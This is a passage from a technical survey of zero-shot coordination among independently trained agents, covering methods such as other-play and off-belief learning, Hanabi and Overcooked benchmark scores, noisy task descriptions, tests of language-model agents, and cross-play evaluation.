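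They nevertheless consider the remedy unsatisfactory, because designers who agree on an arbitrary scoring function have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to do without. They propose that designers share only high-level ideas and not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the boundary is vague. A preference for simple strategies might count as a high-level idea, and it would favour repeating. Wolski and colleagues offer some practical reassurance. In Yokai, the one game they tested, other-play agents from different implementations coordinated as well as agents from separate runs of the same code.

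### Off-belief learning

Self-play has many solutions because its reasoning is circular. The best way to send a signal depends on how the partner reads it, and vice versa. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes this circularity by having each agent interpret everything its partner has done so far as if the partner had been following a policy π₀ that is fixed in advance. The agent then chooses its own action assuming that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on.

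Let o be what the agent has observed and h a complete history of the game, including the parts the agent couldn't see. The value of action a is

Q(a) = Σ B₀(h | o) × [R(h, a) + V₁(h, a)],

where the sum runs over all possible histories. B₀(h | o) is the probability of history h if everyone had followed π₀, R(h, a) is the immediate reward, and V₁(h, a) is the expected later reward if everyone follows π₁ afterwards. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). When T is small, it nearly always takes the action with the highest value.

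For any given π₀ and T, this has exactly one solution. On the last turn there is no later reward, so the values depend only on π₀ and the rules of the game. Those values determine what π₁ does on the last turn, which determines the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start. In principle, every designer who uses the same π₀ gets the same agent.

The usual starting point is a π₀ that acts at random. A random player's choices don't depend on what it sees, so its hints carry only their literal content. Hu and colleagues call the resulting policy grounded, because it relies only on the facts that actions reveal.

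In a small game that illustrates the effect, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal odds, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a lamp on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

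Self-play agents use the lamp to signal the animal and earn 10 with their own partner. But agents in half of the runs learn that "on" means cat, and agents in the other half learn that it means dog, so with strangers they lose 10 about half the time. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the lamp as if Alice had set it at random. A guess would earn him nothing on average, so he declines and earns 0.5. Alice can predict this, and she also knows that Bob will guess correctly if he sees the animal. Her best option is therefore to remove the wall, which earns 10 − 5 = 5. An agent trained simply to respond to a random partner would also expect Bob's future guess to be random, so it would end the game for 1 point instead.

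A complete calculation is impossible in Hanabi, so the researchers approximate it. They first train a neural network to predict a player's own hand, assuming that past moves came from π₀. During training, the agent samples an imaginary hand from this network, simulates its own next move and its partner's reply, and learns from the simulated result.

The grounded policy scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 with agents from other runs, so a team can get more than four fifths of the points in Hanabi without drawing inferences from a partner's choices. Designers can then add conventions in a controlled way. Using the grounded policy (level 1) as the new π₀ produces level 2, which assumes that past hints came from a player who shares useful facts. If a level-2 agent sees its partner avoid a move that looks good, it infers that the partner knows a reason to avoid it. Each later level builds on the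 previous one in the same way.

By level 4, the scores had risen to 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 with unfamiliar partners. Level 4 agents scored 16.76 with a program trained to imitate human players, compared with 13.56 for level 1 and 8.55 for other-play agents. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a measure of how much agents rely on convention, which rises from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

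Off-belief learning guarantees a single solution only when players take turns. If two players act at once in a single round, neither has a past action to interpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. Designers can restore the guarantee by treating one player as moving first without the other seeing the move, but the result may depend on which player they choose to go first.

### Training on a wider range of partners

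A weakness of off-belief learning is that the network that predicts hands learns from games played by one level but has to make predictions in games played by the next. The mismatch is extreme at the start, because random players score almost nothing, while the grounded policy they are used to train reaches about 20 points and gets into situations that random players rarely see.

In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues therefore train the network on situations that the later policy reaches, while still having it interpret the moves as if the earlier policy had made them. They also train each policy on games with the levels directly above and below it, so that its training covers more than its own style of play. At level 5, the score with unfamiliar partners rose from 23.99 to 24.30 in their experiments.

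The second technique also works with recorded games from a particular partner. The researchers added 3,200 games by the program that imitates people, and the gains were modest for so many games. The score with that program rose from 16.19 to 16.64, and the number of games in which their agent's mistake lost the last life fell by more than a quarter.

A more obvious approach is to train one agent with a large and varied population of partners, but this can work poorly, as in the lever game. If every partner learned by self-play, each pulls one of the nine levers with a reward of 1. The agent's best response is to pull one of those nine too, which earns 0.11 on average, because the 0.9 lever never earns anything during training. Adding more partners of the same kind doesn't help. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi before they developed other-play, and it did not produce agents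 that played well with strangers. A population is more useful when it resembles the partners the agent will meet.

### What agents lose without private codes

The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. A stranger here is an agent from another run of the same method.

| Method | Year | With its training partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, predicting which cards are playable | 2020 | 24.09 | 17.65 |
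| Other-play | 2020 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play, predicting which cards are playable | 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 2021 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 2021 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Off-team learning, level 5 | 2022 | 24.34 | 24.30 |
| Self-play with a small bonus for randomness | 2025 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Self-play with a large bonus for randomness | 2025 | 24.49 | 24.46 |

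In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used a standard self-play method that gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices random, but made the bonus much larger than usual. After training, each agent always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability.

Forkel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two players each choose X, Y or Z. The players earn 2 if both choose X or both choose Y, lose 2 if one chooses X and the other Y, and earn 1 if either chooses Z. Self-play settles on X or Y, so agents from different runs can fail when paired. With a large enough bonus, an agent gives X and Y the same probability. With such a partner, X and Y earn nothing on average unless the partner chooses Z, while Z always earns 1, so Z gets the highest probability. Every run then picks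 Z. Forkel and colleagues also prove that in any Dec-POMDP, an idealised version of the method reaches the same policy from every starting point if the bonus is large enough.

The method doesn't need a list of symmetries or a network that predicts hands. One training run took more than 40 hours, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning up to level 6. The method also worked in larger teams. Teams of strangers scored 24.55 with three players, 24.30 with four and 23.59 with five. With the small bonus, teams of four and five strangers scored about 0.3.

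However, an agent that acts randomly during training makes a bad partner for risky plans. Suppose removing the wall in the cat-and-dog game takes 8 points instead of 3, the figure in Forkel and colleagues' version. Removing it still earns 10 − 8 = 2 points if Bob always guesses correctly, compared with 1 for ending the game. But each wrong guess turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 10, so Alice scores more on average by ending the game if Bob is wrong more than 5% of the time. With a bonus large enough to rule out arbitrary codes, Alice learned to end the game. In Yokai, agents trained with such a large bonus could hardly coordinate.

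In two-player Hanabi, agents now lose almost nothing by giving up arbitrary codes, since the best score with unfamiliar partners is only 0.05 below the best self-play score in the table. The grounded policy, which gives up all conventions, scores about 3.5 points less. Strong agents still read meaning into hints, but only meaning that another run of the same method also arrives at.

The loss is 0.1 points in the lever game but half the reward in the cat-and-dog game. The scout and the opener in the burning building would lose the whole benefit of their lamp, because their two codes are symmetric and they have no safe alternative. An opener that refused to assume a code would have to guess, and would choose the safe door half the time. Such robots need a code that their designers agree on in advance, or a way to establish one when they meet.

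Agents from different training runs of one method may score highly together but still do poorly with other partners. In the 2021 experiments by Hu and colleagues, other-play agents used rank hints to indicate which card to play. They averaged 22.81 with an agent that did the same, but only 4.05 with one that used colour hints for this purpose.

### Language models that meet as strangers

Agents built on language models can attempt a task from its description, without training on it. Their actions also have names, which gives them information that the agents in the lever game lack. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such names in compatible ways.

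In the cat-and-dog game, with the removal of the wall again set at 5 points, most pairs of different models earned far less than the 5 points they could have guaranteed. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted in its reasoning that neither code had any inherent advantage, but then treated "on means cat" as the usual choice because "on" and "cat" both came first. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that the natural convention was "on means dog" and guessed accordingly, without considering the option of not guessing.

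Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy of itself did not help. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. Otherwise, it turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the lamp. Stronger models were not reliably better. Two small open models chose the safe strategy, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

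Some models made the same mistake in a reduced version of Hanabi. They interpreted hints by the Good Touch Principle, a convention from human play in which players hint only at cards that the team will eventually play, but their partners had not used it when giving the hints.

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short set of written principles and include it in every agent's instructions. In their version, the agent must reject any plan that depends on a signalling code or division of roles that it could swap for an equivalent one. With these instructions, the models consistently removed the wall. Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of nine tasks, and GPT-5.2 in five. Models that wrote a complete strategy as a program, instead of choosing each move, benefited much less.

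The principles also made agents too cautious. In tasks where partners had time to establish a code during play, the agents kept choosing the safe option. Hayler and colleagues prefer this caution to confident mistakes, but it means agents give up codes they could have checked.

Language models may be less prone to private codes than agents trained by self-play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested Hanabi teams in which one player was Grok 3 Mini and the rest were o4-mini. With copies of themselves, Grok 3 Mini averages 14.9 points and o4-mini averages 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, whereas self-play agents' scores typically fall sharply with unfamiliar partners. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one pair of models, and both had baseline scores too low to drop very far.

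### Learning a partner's convention during play

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins partners whose behaviour it can't influence beforehand and tries to work well with them, usually by observing them and adjusting to what they do. Unlike zero-shot coordination, ad hoc teamwork doesn't assume that the partners' designers have also prepared them for unfamiliar agents.

In a single round of the lever game, the right choice depends on which kind of partner is more common. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 with an other-play partner and nothing with a self-play partner. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent trained with self-play partners would instead choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1. This earns 1/9 with a self-play partner and nothing with an other-play partner. If a fraction q of partners use other-play, the 0.9 lever is better when

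0.9q > (1 − q)/9,

which means when q is above about 11%.

If the game lasts ten rounds and the players can see each other's choices, an agent can combine the two approaches by starting with the 0.9 lever and then copying its partner's last choice. With an other-play partner, it scores 0.9 in every round, for a total of 9. With a self-play partner, it scores nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, also for a total of 9. An agent that always pulled the 0.9 lever would score nothing with the self-play partner.

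Copying can fail if the partner adapts too. Suppose one player starts with the 0.9 lever, the other with a different one, and each copies the other's last choice. They swap levers every round and never match. If each copies only half the time, they have an even chance of matching each round and can keep the same lever once they match. Agents that learn about each other therefore need some way to avoid adjusting at the same time.

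In larger tasks, an agent can't learn a partner's whole policy in one meeting, but it may be able to recognise a familiar type. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups training partners by how well they work together. The similarity of partners i and j is their total reward when they swap teammates, divided by their total reward with their own:

s(i, j) = [J(i, j) + J(j, i)] / [J(i, i) + J(j, j)].

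Here J(i, j) is the reward when i takes the first role and j the second. Two scout-and-opener pairs have a similarity of 1 if they use the same lamp code and 0 if they use opposite codes. An agent that adapts to groups only has to work out which group its partner belongs to. It would still have trouble with a partner whose convention is unlike any in training.

Adapting also requires time and a task that allows mistakes. The agents that Cope and Schoots trained on shuffled channels could learn a stranger's code because their game began with a practice phase. A Hanabi team has no such phase and only three lives. Agents trained with off-belief learning can't benefit from practice even when there is time for it, because they interpret every move as coming from the same fixed policy and so ignore any code that a partner establishes during the game. Hu and colleagues note that people often adapt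 to each other in this way, and that agents would need fundamentally new methods to do the same.

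## Preparing agents whose descriptions of the task differ

Other-play and off-belief learning prepare agents for an unfamiliar partner's habits, but both assume that the partner faces the same task. In the ten-lever game, nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Other-play agents both choose the tenth because it is the only one with a unique payoff. Suppose one developer's simulator wrongly lists the tenth lever at 1 as well. Its agent cannot distinguish the ten levers, so it picks one at random. It matches a correctly informed partner one time in ten, and the pair earns 0.09 on average instead of 0.9, even though both developers used the recommended method.

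### Why separate developers would have different tasks

Separate developers would find it hard to make the task common knowledge. Anwar and colleagues argue that developers would have to agree on every detail of their simulators beforehand or share their code. Companies that don't know one another would struggle to arrange that, and companies that could arrange it could presumably agree on a strategy too. A more realistic assumption is that developers share a general understanding of the task and fill in the details separately.

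Anwar and colleagues propose noisy zero-shot coordination, a version of the problem in which a true task E\* is drawn from a distribution P(E) of possible tasks. Agent A receives a copy of the task, E_A, which may contain errors. Agent A's noise model, P(E_A | E\*), gives the probability of receiving each possible copy when the true task is E\*. Agent B has its own copy and noise model. The agents act in the true task and earn its rewards, but neither sees the true task or the other's copy. Only the distribution of tasks and the noise models are common knowledge.

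In one example, three levers have true rewards of 4.6, 6.0 and 3.9. Agent A's description lists them as 4.4, 7.0 and 3.5, while agent B's lists them as 2.5, 5.0 and 5.6. If each agent pulls the lever that looks best, A pulls the second and B pulls the third, so they fail to coordinate. This happens even though both descriptions are reasonable and A's ranks the levers in the right order.

### Turning many possible tasks into one

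Anwar and colleagues show that this problem is equivalent to ordinary zero-shot coordination in a single larger Dec-POMDP.

| Element | In the larger task |
|---|---|
| State | The ordinary state, together with the true task |
| Starting state | Chance selects both the true task and its starting state |
| Actions | The same as before |
| Transitions | The state changes by the rules of the true task, which itself never changes |
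| What each agent observes | Its ordinary observation, together with its own copy of the task |
| Reward | The reward in the true task |

The true task is now part of the hidden state, and an agent's description of it is one more noisy observation, like a growl in the tiger problem. As the agents act, they can revise their beliefs about which task they are in. For example, if the opener with the outdated map knows that maps are sometimes wrong, it can take two flashes from the scout as evidence that the right-hand door is not bricked up.

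The construction works for any number of agents. If the possible tasks have different sets of states, the larger task has to include the states from all of those tasks, because otherwise the list of states could reveal which task is true.

This reduction lets developers use existing algorithms for zero-shot coordination without changing them. But it still assumes some common knowledge. Developers no longer need identical simulators, but they do need to agree on which tasks are possible and how their simulators tend to go wrong. Exact planning is also harder in the larger task, because an agent needs a policy for every copy it might receive.

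### Two levers seen through noise

A smaller lever game shows how much the noise matters. Suppose the true rewards of two levers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Two agents earn a lever's true reward if they both pull it, and lose 2 if they pull different levers. Each agent sees both rewards with independent errors of standard deviation 2.

Suppose each pulls the lever that looks better. Its choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards it sees. The true difference has variance 4 + 4 = 8, and the agent's own errors add another 8. Half the variance in what each agent sees therefore comes from the true rewards, which both agents share, so the differences they see have a correlation of ½. Two such normal variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

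½ + arcsin(ρ)/π = ½ + 1/6 = 2/3.

The agents agree two thirds of the time. When they do, their lever is worth 6.20 on average, because they are more likely to agree when one lever is much better than the other. Their expected reward is

2/3 × 6.20 − 1/3 × 2 ≈ 3.5.

If the agents ignored what they saw and always pulled lever 1, they would earn 5. With perfect observations, they would always pull the better lever and earn about 6.1. Pulling the lever that looks better beats always pulling lever 1 only if the observation errors have a standard deviation below about 0.7.

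However, the agents can't use a fixed lever if their developers haven't agreed which one is lever 1. If each developer numbers the levers separately, the agents match half the time and earn 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 on average. Only the rewards then distinguish the levers for both agents, so the agents have to rely on them despite the noise. The table shows what they earn when each pulls the lever that looks better to it.

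| Standard deviation of A's errors | Standard deviation of B's errors | How often they agree | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 3.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 75% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 54% | 2.2 |
| 0 | 5 | 62% | 3.1 |

The harm comes mostly from the differences between the agents' errors. If both agents saw the same wrong numbers, with errors of standard deviation 2, they would always agree and earn about 5.8. Two developers who share a flawed simulator can therefore do much better than two who each build their own equally flawed one.

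### Training agents on noisy copies

An agent trained for this problem learns a policy π₁ that depends on its own copy of the task and on both noise models. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

E[J(π₁(· | E₁, N), π₂(· | E₂, N), E)],

where E is the true task, E₁ and E₂ are the two agents' copies, N stands for the noise models, and J is the expected reward in the true task. The average is over true tasks, copies and partner policies π₂. The agents in these experiments have networks with a memory, so they can learn from what their partners have done.

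Anwar and colleagues adapt two methods. Noisy other-play adds one step to ordinary other-play. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a true task and gives each agent a separate noisy copy of it. Each agent acts on its own copy, under its own shuffled labels, but learns from the rewards of the true task.

The second method trains an agent with a varied population of partners. Anwar and colleagues first train eight agents by self-play, with a bonus for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes. They then train a new agent with these partners, concentrating on the ones it coordinates with worst. Training starts without noise, and the noise rises gradually to its full level. Agents failed to learn good policies without this gradual increase.

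With either method, the developer can keep one noise model throughout training or draw a new one each time. In the lever games, the version with many noise models draws each agent's standard deviation from the range 0 to 5. In the other games, the agents also train with partners that move at different speeds or see to different distances.

### Four test games

The first game has three levers, with the same rewards and penalty as the two-lever example, and the agents play it once. In the second, they play it for 16 rounds. They see their noisy copies only at the start, but after each round each sees which lever the other pulled.

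In the third game, two agents explore an 8-by-8 grid, and each sees only the squares around it. One mine has a fixed location and gives a reward of 1. Three others are in random places and give rewards of about 10, 10 and 20, but the agents see these rewards with noise. Both agents have to stand on a mine to get its reward. They can also collect a distant key together, which triples their later rewards. An agent moves on every step, every second step or every fourth step, and it doesn't know its partner's speed. The slowest agents get only eight moves in a 32-step episode, so they usually do better to go to the fixed mine, while fast agents should explore.

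In the fourth game, a barrier separates two agents on mirror-image halves of a grid. To score, they have to stand on matching squares and correctly guess each other's secret token, which has nine possible values and changes at every step. An agent can see its partner's token only if the partner is within view. The average reward rises from 4 beside the barrier to 24 in the farthest column, so the agents benefit from moving apart without losing sight of each other. Each agent sees between 2 and 12 columns and receives a report of how far its partner sees that is right half the time.

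The agent with the shorter view limits the pair in this game. If it sees only two columns, the agents can see each other only beside the barrier, where they earn 4 per step on average. In the farthest column, the agent with the shorter view would have to guess the token, and since each failure loses 1 point, the pair would average only 24/9 − 8/9 ≈ 1.8. An agent with a long view should therefore give up the higher-reward squares, but only if it knows that its partner has a short view.

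### What training with noise achieved

Agents trained by self-play coordinated well with themselves in all four games but generally did badly with others. Agents trained under one fixed noise model did as well as possible with separately trained partners that had the same noise model. But if one agent had a more accurate copy of the task description than the other, they did only as well as if both had the less accurate one. In the repeated lever game, some of these pairs still failed to match in the last round.

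Training over many noise models largely solved this problem. In the repeated game, Anwar and colleagues paired an agent that saw the rewards exactly with one that saw them with errors whose standard deviation was 5. After this training, such pairs did about as well as two agents that both saw the rewards exactly. Nearly all pairs trained this way were matching by the final round, whatever their noise levels.

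The two-lever game suggests how they could do this. Suppose the agent with exact observations always pulls the better lever, and its partner copies it from the second round onwards. They earn 3.1 in the first round on average, then 6.1 in every later round. If the exact agent instead copies its partner, they still match from the second round but earn only 5.4 per round, because the noisier agent often picks the worse lever. To choose the right leader, agents need to know how accurate each of them is. They also need to have trained with partners whose accuracy differs from their own, because otherwise they have had no chance to learn when to lead.

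In the single-round game, training over many noise models made almost no difference, because an agent sees its partner's move too late to learn from it. *Noisy ZSC*, the 2023 workshop version of the work, likewise reports that ignoring noise in the task description was especially harmful in repeated games.

Variety in training also helped slow agents in the grid with mines. Those that had trained with faster partners earned more than slow agents trained by the other methods, because they had learned about the richer mines and used any they happened to see. But even these agents didn't always coordinate by the end of an episode.

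Coordination also became harder as the researchers added agents, up to five in total. The two-lever game shows one reason. Suppose n agents each pull the better-looking lever, with errors of standard deviation 2 as before. The true difference between the levers varies as much as each agent's error. All n agents choose lever 1 only if every error is larger than the true difference with its sign reversed. The reversed difference must then be the smallest of n + 1 equally variable numbers, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). The same holds for lever 2, so all n agents agree with probability 2/(n + 1). This is 67% for two agents, 50% for three and 33% for five. Anwar and colleagues found that larger groups did worse even without noise. Perfectly informed agents could always meet at the best lever, so part of the decline must come from the difficulty of training larger groups.

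### How much the developers still have to share

In the repeated lever game, Anwar and colleagues gave each agent a rough estimate of its partner's noise level, with an error whose standard deviation was 0.5 or 2. Agents trained over many noise models still coordinated well.

This is better than the agents would do with the simple rule "the less accurate agent copies the other". Suppose the true noise levels are 1 and 2 and the estimates have errors of standard deviation 2. Each agent then has a 31% chance of being wrong about which of them is more accurate. About 43% of the time, exactly one of them is wrong, so both try to lead or both try to copy. Since the trained agents still coordinated, they had probably learned a rule that better tolerates such mistakes, perhaps one that also considers the partner's actions.

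The developers may also be wrong about which tasks are likely. In the same game, agents trained as if all reward values were equally likely coordinated about as often as agents trained on the true distribution. The researchers warn that this result may depend on how similar the two distributions are.

A more serious limit is that both developers have to prepare for noise in the same way. When an agent trained over many noise models was paired with one trained under a single noise model, the pair did little better than two agents trained under a single model, apart from a few small gains, such as between slow and medium-speed agents in the grid with mines. A developer therefore can't make up for a partner's narrower training just by training their own agent more thoroughly. Like an industry standard, the method becomes useful once others adopt it.

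The games are also small, and their errors are of known kinds. An agent may misjudge a reward, a speed or a field of view, but it knows that such errors are possible and roughly how large they are. A map that leaves out a staircase is a different kind of error if no developer thought to include missing staircases in the noise model. Anwar and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and ask for more realistic benchmarks.

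### When nobody can say which description is likely

Developers may not agree on how likely each possible task is. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) study an agent that has a finite list of possible models, for instance because experts disagree. The models share the same states, actions and observations, but may differ in how the state changes, what the agent observes and what rewards it receives. The agent looks for a single policy with the best worst-case performance across the models.

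Suppose a single agent in the tiger problem doesn't know whether its microphones are wired the right way round. If it assumes they almost certainly are, it will open a door after a few matching growls. This does well on average, but an agent with reversed wiring would usually open the tiger's door. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) warns more generally that a policy can do well on average under an arbitrary prior but badly in one of the models. It also shows that planning for the worst model over a limited number of steps is in PSPACE, the same complexity class as planning for a known model.

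Neither work includes a partner. If a second agent had a different list of models, or a different view of which is worst, the first agent would again have to predict what the second will do.

### Partners trained for different rewards

Developers can agree on a goal and still train their agents with different rewards. If an agent earns the real reward only rarely, for example by delivering a finished soup, developers usually add small rewards for useful steps such as picking up a dish. This is called reward shaping. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars from different companies, which all aim to reach a destination but weigh speed against safety differently.

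They prepare an agent for such partners in Overcooked by choosing ten sets of weights for six shaping rewards. For each set, they train a varied population and one agent that plays well with every member. These ten agents then vote on every move. The table shows the points these teams earned from the shared goal with partners trained under unknown weights.

| How the agent was trained | Layout with a shared kitchen | First divided layout | Second divided layout |
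|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten voting agents, standard weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten voting agents, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten voting agents, weights spread evenly over the range | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten voting agents, weights chosen by a network that predicts scores | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

Voting alone more than tripled the score in the first layout. Varying the weights helped further, especially when the researchers spread them evenly or chose them with a trained network. Randomly chosen weights can cluster and leave part of the range uncovered. However, the test partners' weights came from the same range and applied to the same six rewards, so the agents had prepared for the kind of difference they faced. The agents also received no noisy copy of their partner's task at test time. They saw its effects only in the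 partner's behaviour, much as they would with an unfamiliar convention.

### Training on many versions of a task

Another approach is to vary the task itself during training, so that an agent depends less on the details of any one version. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) train agents by self-play across a huge number of computer-generated layouts. They report that this helps agents work with new partners, including people, even though each agent trains with only one partner.

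Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combine varied layouts with varied partners. They first train a population by self-play across many layouts and keep early, less skilled versions of its members. A new agent then trains with this population and also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner's actions. In a simple game where two agents must meet at one of two goals, agents trained by the earlier method scored about half as much as the new ones when both the partner and the goal locations were unfamiliar.

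The researchers also had 73 people play Overcooked with agents trained by six methods. The new agents earned the most, and people rated them as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. The new agents had never trained on the two test layouts, whereas agents from four of the other five methods had.

This approach prepares agents for an unfamiliar task that both partners can see correctly. It may also make them less sensitive to small errors in a description, but Zhang and colleagues didn't give the partners conflicting descriptions, so their results don't establish this.

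### When language models fill in the gaps

Agents built on language models often receive the same incomplete task description and fill in the gaps differently. Chacón Sartori (2026) tested this in *The Specification Gap* with 51 programming tasks. In each task, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of a program's functions without communicating. To imitate the different choices that separate developers make, the instructions told one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look up entries by a key.

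The two agents' combined programs passed 58% of their tests when the agents had a full specification that named the data structures, and 25% when they had only the names and inputs of the functions. A single agent passed 89% and 56% with the same two specifications, respectively, but it could also see the code that sets up the shared data, which the pair could not see. Chacón Sartori attributed about 16 percentage points of the gap to the need to coordinate and 11 to the missing code.

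A third agent that received the mismatched halves and the full specification repaired the programs and passed 89% of the tests. Giving it a list of the conflicts between the halves didn't help. These results make a strong case for writing complete specifications, but they don't show that two agents can coordinate perfectly once they have one, because the third agent could make every choice alone. The pair that had the full specification from the start still failed 42% of the tests.

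Agents can also differ in how they describe a location. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of agents that each saw about half the squares of a maze and had to agree on every move. In one exchange between copies of Grok 3, one agent gave coordinates with the row first and the other read them with the column first. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so nothing revealed the mistake. Almost all of the 32 models tested did reliably worse with a copy of themselves than alone with both halves of the map.

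Stronger models tended to avoid the problem by stating their coordinate system in the first message. A weaker model did much better when a stronger one wrote the opening messages and then handed over to it. Designers could require every agent to start by stating its coordinate system. They should also have the agents check it on a square such as (1,2), because a square like (1,1) is the same whichever coordinate comes first.

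A change of wording can alter what a model does. Hayler and colleagues reworded the cat-and-dog game without changing its rewards. When they replaced "light on" and "light off" with red and blue lights, GPT models removed the wall more often, while two smaller open models removed it less often. One of the smaller models also ended the game more often, especially when the description was in German. Some agents had based their codes on alphabetical order, which is risky if their descriptions are in different languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German. The researchers measured how each model's choices shifted but didn't pair an English description with a German one. Agents that read the same website in different languages could face this mismatch.

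The researchers also had a program search for a better instruction than their original principles. The resulting instruction was to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several interpretations by a partner. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this instruction than with the original principles, and some other models improved modestly. The search used only two games, and the researchers acknowledge that the instruction doesn't suit every coordination problem.

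## Testing whether coordination survives misread signals

A team's high score on its own task doesn't show that it could cope with misread signals. A scout and an opener that always find the safe door may share a code that no other robot can interpret. There may have been no smoke during testing. Or the left-hand door may have been safe nearly every time, so the opener could ignore the lamp. A tester has to change one condition at a time to tell these cases apart.

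### The order of the tests

1. Measure self-play. Train several teams separately and score each one with its own members.
2. Fill in a cross-play table by pairing agents from different training runs.
3. Raise one kind of noise at a time, in steps: altered messages, lost messages, implementation errors, perception errors, and errors in the task description.
4. Pair agents that have different amounts of noise.
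5. Bring a newcomer into a team that already works.
6. Compare the team with one that has full information.

Testing starts with self-play because two agents that never learned the task will fail together even if their conventions match. Wolski and colleagues trained 22 versions of other-play on the card game Yokai and discarded 11 because their average self-play score was below 5. A tester who discards failed runs should report how many there were, since the remaining results describe only the successful ones.

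Agents built on language models may have no training run of their own. When a model writes its strategies as programs, Hayler and colleagues treat each program as equivalent to one training run. When agents instead choose their moves one at a time, they count it as self-play if both agents use the same model and prompt.

### Reading a cross-play table

Suppose a designer trains four scout-and-opener pairs, A to D, and then swaps members between pairs. The invented numbers in this table show how often the opener picks the safe door. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

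| Invented scores | Opener A | Opener B | Opener C | Opener D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout A | 98% | 97% | 2% | 50% |
| Scout B | 97% | 98% | 3% | 51% |
| Scout C | 2% | 3% | 98% | 49% |
| Scout D | 96% | 95% | 4% | 98% |

The self-play score, the average of the diagonal, is 98%. The cross-play score, the average of all other entries, is 46%. Most cross-play pairs either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, so it would be misleading to read the 46% as evidence that unfamiliar partners are guessing.

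Runs A and B learned the same code, and run C learned the reverse. Opener C scores 2% with scout A, much worse than guessing, so it must be reading the signals reliably and giving them the opposite meaning. Run C needs an agreement about the code. Opener D does no better than chance with any scout but its own. Scout D works well with openers A and B, so it must use the same code as they do, and the problem must be in opener D. Opener D needs more varied training, perhaps because it trained only with scout D's short flashes and can't interpret longer ones.

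*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the cat-and-dog game so that all the failures are like opener D's. After seeing the animal, Alice presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, so he can always be right without he and Alice agreeing on which button to use. Agents from separate self-play runs still failed when paired, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

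The number of runs matters too. In one version of other-play, Wolski and colleagues found that three of eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest. If every run plays every other, 36 of the 56 pairings include at least one of those three. The pairings also share agents, so the 56 results are not independent. To estimate the uncertainty, Wolski and colleagues used only one cross-run pairing per run.

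Using agents from different programs made little difference in these tests. Agents from versions that differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule scored 4.85 together, while agents from separate runs of the same version scored 4.89.

### Raising the noise

Adding noise can show how a pair of agents uses a signal, because the effect on their score depends on whether they share a code. If smoke flips 20% of the signals in the invented example, scout A's score with opener B, who shares its code, falls from 97% to about 78%. Its score with opener C, who uses the opposite code, rises from 2% to about 21%, because a flipped signal sends opener C to the safe door. Its score with opener D, who can't use the signal, stays at 50%.

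The tester has to raise each kind of noise separately because different kinds can produce the same score but need different remedies. If opener B reads every signal correctly but opens the wrong door 20% of the time, its score with scout A also falls to 78%. Sending each signal three times and taking a majority vote would raise the score to about 87% if smoke were causing the errors, but it wouldn't correct B's slips in opening doors.

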